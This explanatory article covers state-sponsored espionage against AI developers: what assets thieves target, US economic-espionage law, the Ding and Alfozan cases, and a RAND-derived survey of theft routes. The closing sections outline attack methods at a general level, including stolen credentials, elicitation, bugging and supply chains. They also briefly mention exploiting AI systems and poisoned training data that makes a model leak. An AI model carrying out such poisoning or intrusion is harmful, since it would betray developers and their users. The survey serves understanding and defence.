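# State-sponsored espionage against AI developers: the theft of source code and model know-how

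## What an AI developer has that others want to copy

State-sponsored espionage against AI developers is the attempt by governments, or by companies and individuals with ties to them, to copy the developers' unpublished code, methods and models. The main targets are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field. This spending pays for computing, data and specialised staff. It also produces knowledge of what works, and a competitor who obtains that knowledge need not repeat the experiments behind it.

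### How developers make a model

Modern AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It feeds examples to the network, measures the network's mistakes and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them, then repeats this a vast number of times.

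AI development happens in stages, and each stage produces something a developer may want to keep secret. Most commercial developers disclose little about these stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives an unusually complete view of them, because a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published six models and nearly all the material behind them.

To build a model, staff first collect text, images and computer code, remove duplicates, filter out unwanted material and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from. The university's team released 21.6 terabytes of training data. About 10 trillion of its tokens (words or pieces of words) were synthetic, meaning the team's own programs generated them. This stage produces both the dataset and knowledge of which sources, filters and proportions improved the model.

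In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token across the whole dataset. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so a developer needs software that divides the calculation among them. Because mistakes at this scale are expensive, the *K2-Horizon* team settled its main choices beforehand through small experiments. It fitted a rule for how the learning rate, which governs the size of each adjustment to the weights, should change with the size of the model. It also chose its data mixture, which was heavy in web text, by predicting how each candidate would score at full scale instead of relying on the scores from small trials. A rival would want the training software, those two decisions and the results that led to them.

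Pre-training yields a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then refine in post-training. They train it on worked examples and use reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For its largest model, the university's team trained five specialist models separately, in fields such as search and scientific reasoning, and then merged their weights into one model, a step that takes a few minutes. The secrets of post-training are the practice tasks, the scoring programs and the order of the steps. These secrets matter more than they used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

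Finally, engineers combine the model with filters, search tools and other software and offer it as a service. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers, while the weights stay on machines the developer controls. The code that answers many requests quickly and cheaply is valuable in its own right.

### Weights, source code, data and compute

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and a developer can store them as one large file. The largest *K2-Horizon* model has about 379 billion weights, which take up 758 gigabytes at two bytes each. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights but takes up only 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on its release in July. The file is this small because Moonshot stores the weights in a four-bit format, or half a byte each, according to the model card,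 *Kimi K3*.

Such a file can be used at once. When Willison wrote about the release of Kimi K3, OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, already listed it from seven providers. Moonshot had published the file on purpose, but the speed suggests how little else is needed to use a set of weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), lists only two further requirements: the computing power to run the model, and its architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections fixed before training starts. An attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

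Source code consists of the human-readable programs that a developer uses to prepare data and to train, test and serve models. The *K2-Horizon* release contains 17 repositories of it. A thief who takes training code still has to find data and chips and train a model, so code is slower to exploit than weights, but it can be used to train more than one model.

RAND argued in 2024 that developers have less exclusive control over training data because they often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. That argument holds for raw web pages but less well for trillions of synthetic tokens, which exist nowhere else until the developer releases them.

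Compute is the processing power used to train or run models. A developer must make, buy or rent it, because chips cannot be copied over a network. However, the designs of the chips and the software that connects them can be stolen like any other document or program.

Developers can release some of these assets while withholding others, and they do. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 criteria for disclosing how pre-training was done. Twenty-seven were open-weight releases, where anyone may download the weights but gets limited access to the rest. None of the 27 gave access to the training code or a sufficient breakdown of the subject areas in the training data, and the best of them met 10 of the 24 criteria. The audit covered published documents and did not establish why developers left things out, but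 it shows that a company can release its weights publicly and still have most of its methods to protect.

### Algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that extends the earlier work on weights, is mainly about those methods. It defines an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for example by making it more capable or cheaper to run. The definition covers both the idea and its practical implementation, but excludes weights, raw datasets and compute. It also excludes public general knowledge, unless a company has packaged that knowledge into its own implementation.

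Source code and insights overlap only partly. Much code is routine, and stealing it mainly saves time. An insight may be a single sentence, a few lines of code or a system of tens of thousands of lines, and it may exist before anyone has written any code.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights by the stage at which they apply:

- Training insights change what developers train or how they train it. An example is the "Chinchilla" result of 2022, which showed that many developers had been making their models too large: for the same compute, they would do better with a smaller model and more data.
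- Post-training insights improve a base model afterwards, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then rewards the main model for answers that the second model rates highly.
- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or better in use. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks the draft, which takes less time than having the large model write every token itself.

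The borders are loose. The study lists distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, under both training and deployment.

A stolen weight file gives its holder one working model with no further research, whereas a stolen insight provides no model but can improve every one the holder trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training with human feedback: a government or company that had learned the technique before its publication could have made each of its later models much more useful. The gain depends on the recipient. An organisation without chips, data and engineers cannot carry out a training recipe, though it might sell the recipe to one that can. Using stolen weights takes far fewer of these resources. Access to the weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

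According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, how hard an insight is to protect depends on size, access, medium and observability, and how much it is worth to others depends on transferability and shelf life.

| Property | What to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information does the insight contain? | One person can memorise a short idea; a large system is harder to take |
| Access | How many people need it for their work? | Every additional person or account is another possible leak |
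| Medium | Does it exist as code, documents, slides, weights or memory? | The medium determines which methods of theft can succeed |
| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from the product? | Competitors can reconstruct a visible method without stealing it |
| Transferability | Does it work with other models, chips and tasks? | A widely usable method is worth more to a thief |
| Shelf life | How soon will others surpass it or discover it themselves? | Some advantages last weeks, others years |

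The RAND study found no strong link between an insight's value and its size, so the most valuable insights are not necessarily the hardest to steal. The transformer is a good example of a valuable but compact insight. The finding is a judgement informed by a workshop and interviews with specialists, not a measurement.

### Three cases

Before 2017 the leading language models used recurrent networks, especially a type called LSTM, which process text one step at a time. The transformer processes the whole sequence at once, using attention, a mechanism that picks out which parts of the input matter for each word. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, takes one sentence of its abstract to propose building the network from attention alone, without recurrence. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors, recalled in *AI Transformed*, an interview in The Batch, that he had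 heard colleagues in a hallway at Google proposing to replace LSTMs, a conversation anyone else there could also have heard.

An eavesdropper would have learned of a direction to try, but not whether it worked, because the remark was still one of the many proposals that a research group discusses. Experiments on two translation tasks then showed that the new design gave better results after much less training time. A rival who heard the same few words from someone who knew those results would have known where to invest. Even the smallest insights therefore consist of an idea and the knowledge that it works, and both can be passed on in a conversation.

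The unpublished transformer's other properties were also bad for the defender. It transfers to images and speech as well as text, and it has lasted. *K2-Horizon* still uses the architecture nine years later. Under the RAND definition, the idea was an insight to protect only until June 2017, when Google published it and it became general knowledge.

A full training pipeline runs from raw data to finished model, and nobody could repeat one from memory. Many engineers need access to parts of it, but outsiders who use the finished model see little of how the developer made it. A pipeline also transfers imperfectly, even inside one organisation. When the *K2-Horizon* team applied its mathematics training to its smallest model, the process broke down as the model's outputs lost their variety, and the team had to alternate between mathematics and coding instead.

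That repair is itself an insight, and it can be described in one line. So can another finding from the same work, that for two of the smaller models a coding specialist turned out better when its training started from a model already trained on mathematics. A pipeline's size protects the complete system much better than its parts, because the pipeline contains many small lessons like these, and an employee could pass on each one without touching a file.

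The software that runs a cluster of AI chips is a borderline case under the definition. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, including such software. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the US Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, describes more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on Google's own AI chips, the software through which the chips communicate and carry out tasks, and the software that coordinates thousands of them as one supercomputer.

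This material fits the definition because it makes training and serving large models possible at that scale, even though it includes no model or method of learning. The chip designs themselves are a borderline case, because the RAND study counts compute as a separate input. Like a pipeline, the material is bulky and customers cannot see it. It may be harder to transfer, since much of it concerned hardware that Google had designed for itself. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and the word "modifying" suggests that he expected some work to remain. The form of the material also matters, because pages that explain how a system works may be more useful than its code to an engineer with different chips.

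### One method in several places

A method usually exists in more than one form. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that needs much less compute than its competitors use. The recipe is in the team's code repository, in internal documents and in the heads of the people who developed it. Dr Chen, a researcher on the data team, wants to know how the recipe depends on the choice of data, so she asks a colleague on Slack. He pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop.

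Nobody has acted maliciously, but the company now has two more copies to defend. Locking the repository that evening would not secure the channel, the laptop or what Dr Chen remembers. An outsider can break into an account to get the code, steal the document from a device, or draw the main points out of a researcher over dinner. The company keeps no record of who has read the recipe, so it cannot tell how many copies exist.

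Locking the repository would still be worthwhile, because a person who has worked on a large system remembers the idea and perhaps a few settings, but not the thousands of lines that make it run reliably. A thief without those lines has months of engineering ahead. But a person can remember all of a method that fits into a sentence. Developers can keep weights on a few servers and off laptops, because most people who use a model never need to read the file. They cannot do the same with a method that researchers must understand to do their jobs, which is why the RAND study describes the complete isolation of insights as extremely difficult and possibly infeasible.

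## When a theft counts as state-sponsored espionage

Neither a suspect's country of origin nor the fact that a company there would profit shows that a government was involved in a theft, although news reports often call thefts state-sponsored for these reasons. Government involvement affects which crime prosecutors can charge and whether other governments can fairly hold a state responsible. It also means that the threat to a developer may not end with an arrest, as it would if an engineer had acted alone, because an intelligence service can send someone else.

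### Four kinds of state involvement

A state can direct a theft, support or reward it, tolerate it, or merely benefit from it.

In a directed theft, officials order the operation and their own officers or recruits carry it out. In the best-known American case, Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, invited engineers from Western aerospace companies to give talks in China and then pressed them for their employers' designs. A jury in Ohio convicted him in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. China's government called the charges a fabrication.

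A state supports or rewards a theft when it gives money, a job or a contract to someone who steals on their own initiative. Officials may know that the material is stolen, or may choose not to ask. American prosecutors often point to China's talent programmes, which offer funding to skilled people who come to work in the country. Taking part in such a programme is weak evidence of state-sponsored theft by itself, since most applicants have stolen nothing and many governments pay to attract scientists from abroad.

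Toleration means that the authorities know of a theft and choose not to act. This is hard to establish from outside, because a government that does not investigate or extradite a suspect may lack evidence or an extradition treaty.

Finally, a state may benefit without any official knowing about the theft. If a start-up builds a better computing cluster from stolen designs, its government gains a stronger industry, more tax revenue and perhaps a new supplier for its army. Almost any successful theft by a domestic company would benefit the state in this way, so benefit alone is a poor test of sponsorship. The term "state-sponsored" fits thefts that a government directs or knowingly supports or rewards.

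International law is even stricter. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under these articles, a private person's conduct counts as the state's if that person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Funding alone is generally not enough.

### The two crimes in US law

The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two separate offences, economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) and theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832). Both require a trade secret, which is information that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect and that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. It can be in any form, so a training method that exists only in employees' heads could qualify, but it would be much harder to prove what the method was and that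 someone took it than if it were in a file.

To prove theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received the secret without permission. They must also show that the defendant meant to use it for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce.

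Economic espionage involves the same acts but a different purpose. According to the law firm Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage*, the defendant must have taken or passed on information without authorisation, known that it was proprietary, and intended or known that the offence would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. The information must also have actually been a trade secret. A foreign instrumentality is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. This can include a state-owned company, but a private company does not qualify merely because it is foreign.

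| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is meant to gain | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any kind, including strategic or reputational |
| Injury to the owner | The defendant must intend it or know of it | Not required |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
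| Maximum fine per count for an individual | $250,000 | $5 million |

The foreign-benefit element concerns the thief's state of mind, so the foreign government need not have done anything. Before his trial, Linwei Ding, the Google engineer discussed earlier, argued that he could not be charged with "espionage" because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He held that the statute requires only that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government, even if no state sponsored it and the secrets were never disclosed.

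Economic espionage and state-sponsored theft therefore overlap but are not the same. Someone who steals a method to offer it to a ministry he has had no contact with commits economic espionage, although no state sponsored him. If an intelligence service paid for a theft through a front company, and the engineer who copied the files believed the customer was private, he would be guilty of theft of trade secrets but not of economic espionage, even though a state had directed the operation.

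### Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. From May 2022 he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The charges were based on the more than 2,000 of those pages that contained the trade secrets. Prosecutors grouped the secrets into seven categories and brought one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each.

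The order of events decided the case:

| Period | What Ding did with the files | What he was doing in China |
|---|---|---|
| May to June 2022 | Began uploading them | Discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a start-up |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Uploads continued at intervals | Spent five months there and met investors |
| Spring 2023 | Uploads ended | Was setting up his own company, Zhisuan |
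| September to December 2023 | Kept them in the cloud account | Sought work with state-controlled bodies and applied to a talent plan in Shanghai |
| December 2023 | Downloaded them to his own computer, less than two weeks before resigning | Remained Zhisuan's chief executive |

Much of the evidence of theft was damaging. In a November 2023 document, which Mint quotes from the indictment, Zhisuan said it had experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and needed only to "replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's Google badge to make it look as though Ding was at the office while he was in China.

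The evidence of a link to the state was weaker and came later. The Department of Justice relied on Ding's talent plan application, in which he wrote that he would help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. It also said he intended to benefit two Chinese government-controlled entities by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and working with them on custom chips. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury Ding had for months "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did". In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

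Chhabria had doubted the espionage theory from the start. At a hearing in April 2025, he said he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. In the ruling that let the charges go ahead, he thought Ding's approaches to public universities and city governments could support them. He was much less convinced that Ding had meant to help China's national AI programme rather than to help himself by using an opportunity the government was offering.

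After the trial, Chhabria upheld the seven theft convictions and asked for more argument on the other seven. The difficulty was that the uploads ended in spring 2023 and Ding's dealings with state bodies began only that autumn. Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned from as early as May 2022 to make his company succeed by partnering with the Chinese government, and that a reasonable jury could infer this from what he did later. Chhabria found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from his behaviour in September or October.

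The December download came after those dealings, so it might have closed the gap. The prosecution called it part of one continuing scheme. But the judge said prosecutors had never argued to the jury that the download was itself a theft of trade secrets, which an economic espionage count requires. Ding's lawyer said the government could have fixed the problem with a few sentences at trial.

On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage. His order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), gives three reasons. Nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that he meant to hand the secrets to anyone in the government, and the evidence from autumn 2023 suggested only that he had by then formed an intent to "make money off the Chinese government". Selling to a government benefits it in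 the sense that any supplier benefits its customer, but the acquittal did not depend only on whether such a benefit counts, because Ding formed the intent too late in any case.

*Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judge described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". At sentencing, however, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The two remarks are compatible if the copying was thorough but the plans for using the copies were not. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) say the case illustrates how a defendant's ineptitude, as well as timing, can undermine proof that he meant to benefit a foreign state.

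On 1 September, Chhabria imposed a sentence of 12 months less one day in prison, two years of supervised release, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, NDTV Profit reports, and the judge went above it because he thought that range did not reflect how serious the conduct was.

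In October the US State Department sanctioned Ding's business network while he was appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The executive branch can impose sanctions without the proof a jury needs, so they add no finding about the Chinese state.

Judging by the public evidence, Ding stole the files for himself and hoped that a government would later pay him. Nobody has shown that an official asked for the files, paid for them or received them. If the talent plan had accepted him, Shanghai's authorities would have funded a man with stolen documents. Whether that counted as rewarding the theft would have depended on what they knew about it.

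Prosecutors have also struggled in cases where the state connection was clear. A federal judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a chipmaker owned by the Chinese state, of economic espionage and conspiracy (Daily Journal, *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*). Companies in the Pangang Group were the first Chinese state-owned defendants under the Economic Espionage Act (Sidley, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*). Their trial opened on 7 July 2026, and a week later the government permanently dropped the case without giving a reason. An acquittal or dismissal does not prove that no state was involved, so the number of espionage charges filed is a bad measure of how much state-sponsored theft takes place.

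### Abdulrahman Alfozan

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, is alleged to have used a method closer to what most people think of as spying, but so far he faces a much lesser charge. He has pleaded not guilty and has not yet been tried, so everything that follows about his conduct is an allegation.

The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the complaint against Alfozan, who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, staff found a recorder plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped the device in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. Security cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or attend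 meetings there. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

The device was a cheap, widely sold electronics board about the size of a thumb, with a microphone and a memory card. OpenAI later found another device in his bag, according to ABC Color's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026). The company reported him to the FBI, and federal agents arrested him on 9 October.

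Officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from foreign threats. The charge, however, is intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. Prosecutors would have to show only that the defendant used, or tried to use, a device to unlawfully intercept other people's conversations. They would not have to show that the case involved a trade secret or a foreign government.

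During arguments over bail in October, prosecutors said that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They left the motive open. In a filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), they argued that his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reports that they also said a member of the Saudi military had booked and paid for a flight for Alfozan's wife and son several days after the arrest. Judge Alex Tse decided on 19 October that Alfozan might flee and kept him in jail.

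A further filing in November described hundreds of audio files that investigators had found on Alfozan's computer and phone, dozens of them from meetings and conversations at OpenAI during September. He had allegedly used AI to transcribe recordings, sorted them by date, renamed them by content and uploaded some to Dropbox. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* adds that his phone held pictures of a partnership document marked confidential. He denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia.

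The account of the files, if accurate, describes a sustained effort to collect and organise what was said in those meetings, but it does not identify a customer. The Saudi royal family has thousands of members, many of them in business as well as government, so contact with one of them leaves open whether that person was acting for the state. A job offer could be an attempt to buy OpenAI's secrets or ordinary recruitment of an engineer with degrees from MIT and Berkeley. The flight is harder to explain as recruitment, but helping a man's family leave the country after his arrest does not show that anyone had asked him to make recordings.

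In the week before the decisive hearing, prosecutors conceded to the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the hearing on 24 November, they said that one device held 540 recordings and that his computer contained trade-secret material. This may be consistent with their earlier statement, since a person can possess such material at work without stealing it.

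Tse ordered the defendant's release on a $1 million bond, with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'* reports the defence plans to ask for a delay. The investigation could lead to further charges.

OpenAI has said it found no sign that anyone took model weights or source code. That limits the possible loss, but the loss could still be serious because executives in such a room might well discuss which research directions had worked.

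### Spying for security and spying for companies

American officials say that all states may spy to protect their security, but none should steal secrets to help its own companies compete. President Obama put this rule into a directive on electronic surveillance in January 2014. It allowed US agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the security of the United States or its partners and allies, not to give American companies a commercial advantage. President Biden kept the rule in an executive order in 2022.

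Two months after Obama's directive, *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* published documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described how the agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. The NSA wanted to find out whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military and to understand its equipment well enough to spy on the foreign customers who used it. According to *Der Spiegel*, the agency obtained emails and secret source code for some products. The White House replied that the United States does not give the intelligence it collects to American companies to make them more competitive. None of the published documents showed the NSA doing so with Huawei's code.

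By the standard applied to Xu Yanjun, the NSA's copying of Huawei's code was a directed theft of a company's source code. The United States defends the copying by citing its purpose, but section 1831 of the Economic Espionage Act makes no exception for that kind of purpose. In his 2025 ruling, Chhabria noted that the "benefit" to a foreign government can be strategic or tactical. If China had an identical statute, it would cover an NSA officer who copied Huawei's code for military intelligence. The American act exempts the lawful activity of American government bodies, but not that of other countries' government bodies.

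China demanded an explanation for the Huawei operation. When the United States charged five Chinese military officers in May 2014 with hacking American companies, China's foreign ministry denied that the country's government or army had ever stolen trade secrets by computer. The defence ministry accused the United States of double standards and cited Snowden. In 2023, China's Ministry of State Security accused the United States of having penetrated Huawei's servers since 2009.

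In September 2015 Obama and President Xi Jinping nevertheless announced an agreement that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft by computer of intellectual property, including trade secrets, with the intent of giving its companies or industries a competitive advantage. The G20 countries endorsed a similar principle that November.

The understanding covers theft that a government directs or knowingly supports, but it is unclear whether it covers theft that a government only tolerates. It excludes spying for security purposes, and it covers hidden microphones or recruited employees only if they are used in theft by computer. It has no means of enforcement, and its effect is disputed. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups in China had fallen sharply, but that the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the understanding. By 2018 American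 officials were accusing China of breaking its promise, which China denied.

There is a reasonable case for the American distinction. Governments that spy on each other's armies are on roughly equal terms, whereas a private company cannot retaliate against a foreign intelligence service. A ban on commercial theft also protects companies in every country, including China's. But the country whose companies already lead gives up the least under this rule, because those companies have less to gain from stolen designs. The rule is also easier to follow for governments that do not own large industrial companies.

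The distinction is very hard to apply to AI, because one training method can improve both a customer-service product and a military system. American officials treat economic and security interests as one. In the statement on Alfozan's arrest, the FBI director, Kash Patel, said that protecting American AI was essential to both economic strength and national security. A foreign intelligence chief who agreed with him could describe the theft of a frontier developer's methods as a security operation, and nobody could disprove that from the theft alone. Later events would provide better evidence, especially whether the stolen method appeared in the products of that country's companies.

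### When the suspect is a rival company

Companies also accuse each other of thefts that involve no government. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees for trade-secret theft. The complaint alleges a broad effort to obtain Apple's confidential information through former employees, recruiting practices and suppliers, according to *OpenAI's first hardware device will be a speaker, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a Reuters report carried by DZRH News. Apple says OpenAI wanted to speed up its move into consumer products. Apple has yet to prove these claims in court.

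An intelligence service might use the same people for the same purpose, so the victim often cannot tell at first which kind of opponent it faces, and the remedies differ greatly between the two. Since 2016, a federal statute has let the owner of a trade secret sue in civil court, where it need only show that its account is more likely true than not. The owner can demand the other side's documents and seek damages or an order to stop using the secret. OpenAI can hardly ignore such an order because it has offices and assets in the United States. The litigation over Pangang, by contrast, lasted more than a decade and included a dispute over whether a state-owned company has immunity.

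Civil law also protects much of the movement of know-how between companies. A federal court may not use the 2016 statute to stop someone from taking a new job merely because of what they know; it needs evidence that they threaten to misuse a secret. California, where many frontier developers are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A researcher there can leave one developer and soon start at another, taking years of general skill and a good sense of which experiments failed. She may not take or use her former employer's trade secrets, but when a secret is one sentence long, even an honest researcher may find it hard to separate from her general skill.

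## How code and know-how leave a company

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which an AI developer can lose know-how. They took 38 from RAND's earlier study of model weights, because most attacks that could reach weights could also reach code and documents. The other six are specific to insights, mainly because people can talk about an insight or show it on a screen. They are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, glancing at someone's screen, drawing a researcher out in conversation, former employees who remember secrets, and poisoned training data that later makes a model leak.

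| Category | Routes | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Uses a software flaw to give commands to someone else's computer |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | Gets hold of a real user's password, key or login session |
| Undermining access control | 2 | Defeats the system that checks who may enter |
| Bypassing access control | 2 | Finds a setting or a spare copy that nobody locked |
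| AI-specific routes | 5 | Exploits AI models or the software around them |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Obtains information through people |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 9 | Watches, listens, taps lines or reaches isolated networks |
| Physical access | 9 | Gets to a device, or close enough to read it |
| Supply chain | 4 | Goes through the products and firms the company relies on |

Operations usually combine several routes. For example, a stolen password may be useful only because someone stored a secret document in the wrong place.

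### Break-ins and stolen passwords

Many of the software flaws that attackers use are old ones that the maker has already fixed, but the victim has not installed the update. A flaw that the maker does not yet know about, called a zero-day, is worth far more, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million. RAND estimated in 2017 that an outsider discloses such a flaw nearly seven years, on average, after an exploit developer discovers it. Research groups are especially exposed because they use many kinds of software, often from home, and tend to care more about having working tools than about updating them promptly.

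It is often easier to log in with someone else's credentials than to break in another way. An attacker can trick an employee into revealing a password. AI researchers are used to strangers asking about their work, which gives an attacker an excuse for writing to them. An attacker can also find passwords in code, since about 5.5 of every 1,000 changes that programmers save on GitHub, the code-hosting service, contain an unprotected password or key. A second check at login, such as a code sent to a phone, stops many of these attacks but not the more advanced ones.

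In November 2023, a group that the US government identifies with Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into Microsoft, which develops AI and runs data centres for other developers. The group guessed the password to an old test account that had no multi-factor authentication, then used the account to steal emails from senior managers and from security and legal staff. Microsoft detected the intrusion in January 2024. In March, it said the group had used information from the emails to enter some of the company's source code repositories.

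Earlier in 2023, a different group used a cryptographic key it had obtained, one that Microsoft's systems use to confirm who a user is, to forge logins. It read the email of 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. Microsoft and American officials link the group to China, which denied involvement.

Sometimes spies don't need to break in, because someone has left a database open to the internet or a security policy is not enforced. More than 11 per cent of reported US data breaches involved accidental disclosure by the organisation itself, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Staff also rarely guard spare copies of code and know-how as carefully as the main repository. At an AI developer, these include chat logs, notebooks on laptops, abandoned versions of code and drafts of conference papers.

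### Through people

An intelligence service can recruit an employee by paying them, exploiting their anger at the company, starting a romance with them, or threatening them. Blackmailers often create their own leverage by asking for a small favour that seems harmless, then telling the employee it was a crime and demanding more. Instead of recruiting an insider, a service can train its own candidate long before it chooses a target, then help that person get hired. It can also pressure the company itself by making an investment or grant that looks innocent and later using it to demand access.

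In elicitation, a skilled questioner steers an ordinary conversation, at a poster session or over dinner, towards what he wants to know. The researcher may never realise that the conversation had a purpose. The field rewards open discussion, and researchers cannot always tell which details their employer regards as secret. Encryption and passwords do not prevent elicitation, because the researcher is entitled to know the information he gives away.

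### Watching, listening and getting to the devices

A hidden microphone or camera may be enough to steal an insight that fits on a whiteboard. A microphone is much less useful for stealing model weights, except perhaps to learn something that helps with a larger operation.

Governments have planted listening devices in meeting rooms for decades. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which American officials did not find until 1952. In 2004 Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and bugged the cabinet room during negotiations over oil revenue worth billions of dollars. Prosecutors accuse Alfozan of using the same basic method at OpenAI.

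An attacker may not need to bring a device, because modern meeting rooms already contain cameras, microphones and conferencing systems that can be taken over remotely. Even ordinary objects can reveal speech. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of a crisp packet, which vibrated slightly as people talked.

Looking at a screen can be an effective way to steal information. In a 2016 trial at 46 companies in eight countries, testers saw sensitive information in 91 per cent of their attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. 3M, which sponsored the trial, sells privacy filters for screens, but the result is plausible for open-plan offices.

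Employees also carry laptops to conferences, hotels and airports, where thieves can take them and border officials can inspect them. At the extreme, a government can send soldiers to seize data centres, as Myanmar's army did during the 2021 coup, though mainly in territory it controls.

### Through suppliers

Even a company with excellent security depends on other companies' products. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world. According to reports published in 2015, the NSA intercepted network equipment on its way to Syria's state telecommunications company, altered it and sent it on. An AI developer's cloud provider, chat service and code host all handle information about its methods. A front company might also offer consulting or a research partnership as a pretext for asking technical questions.

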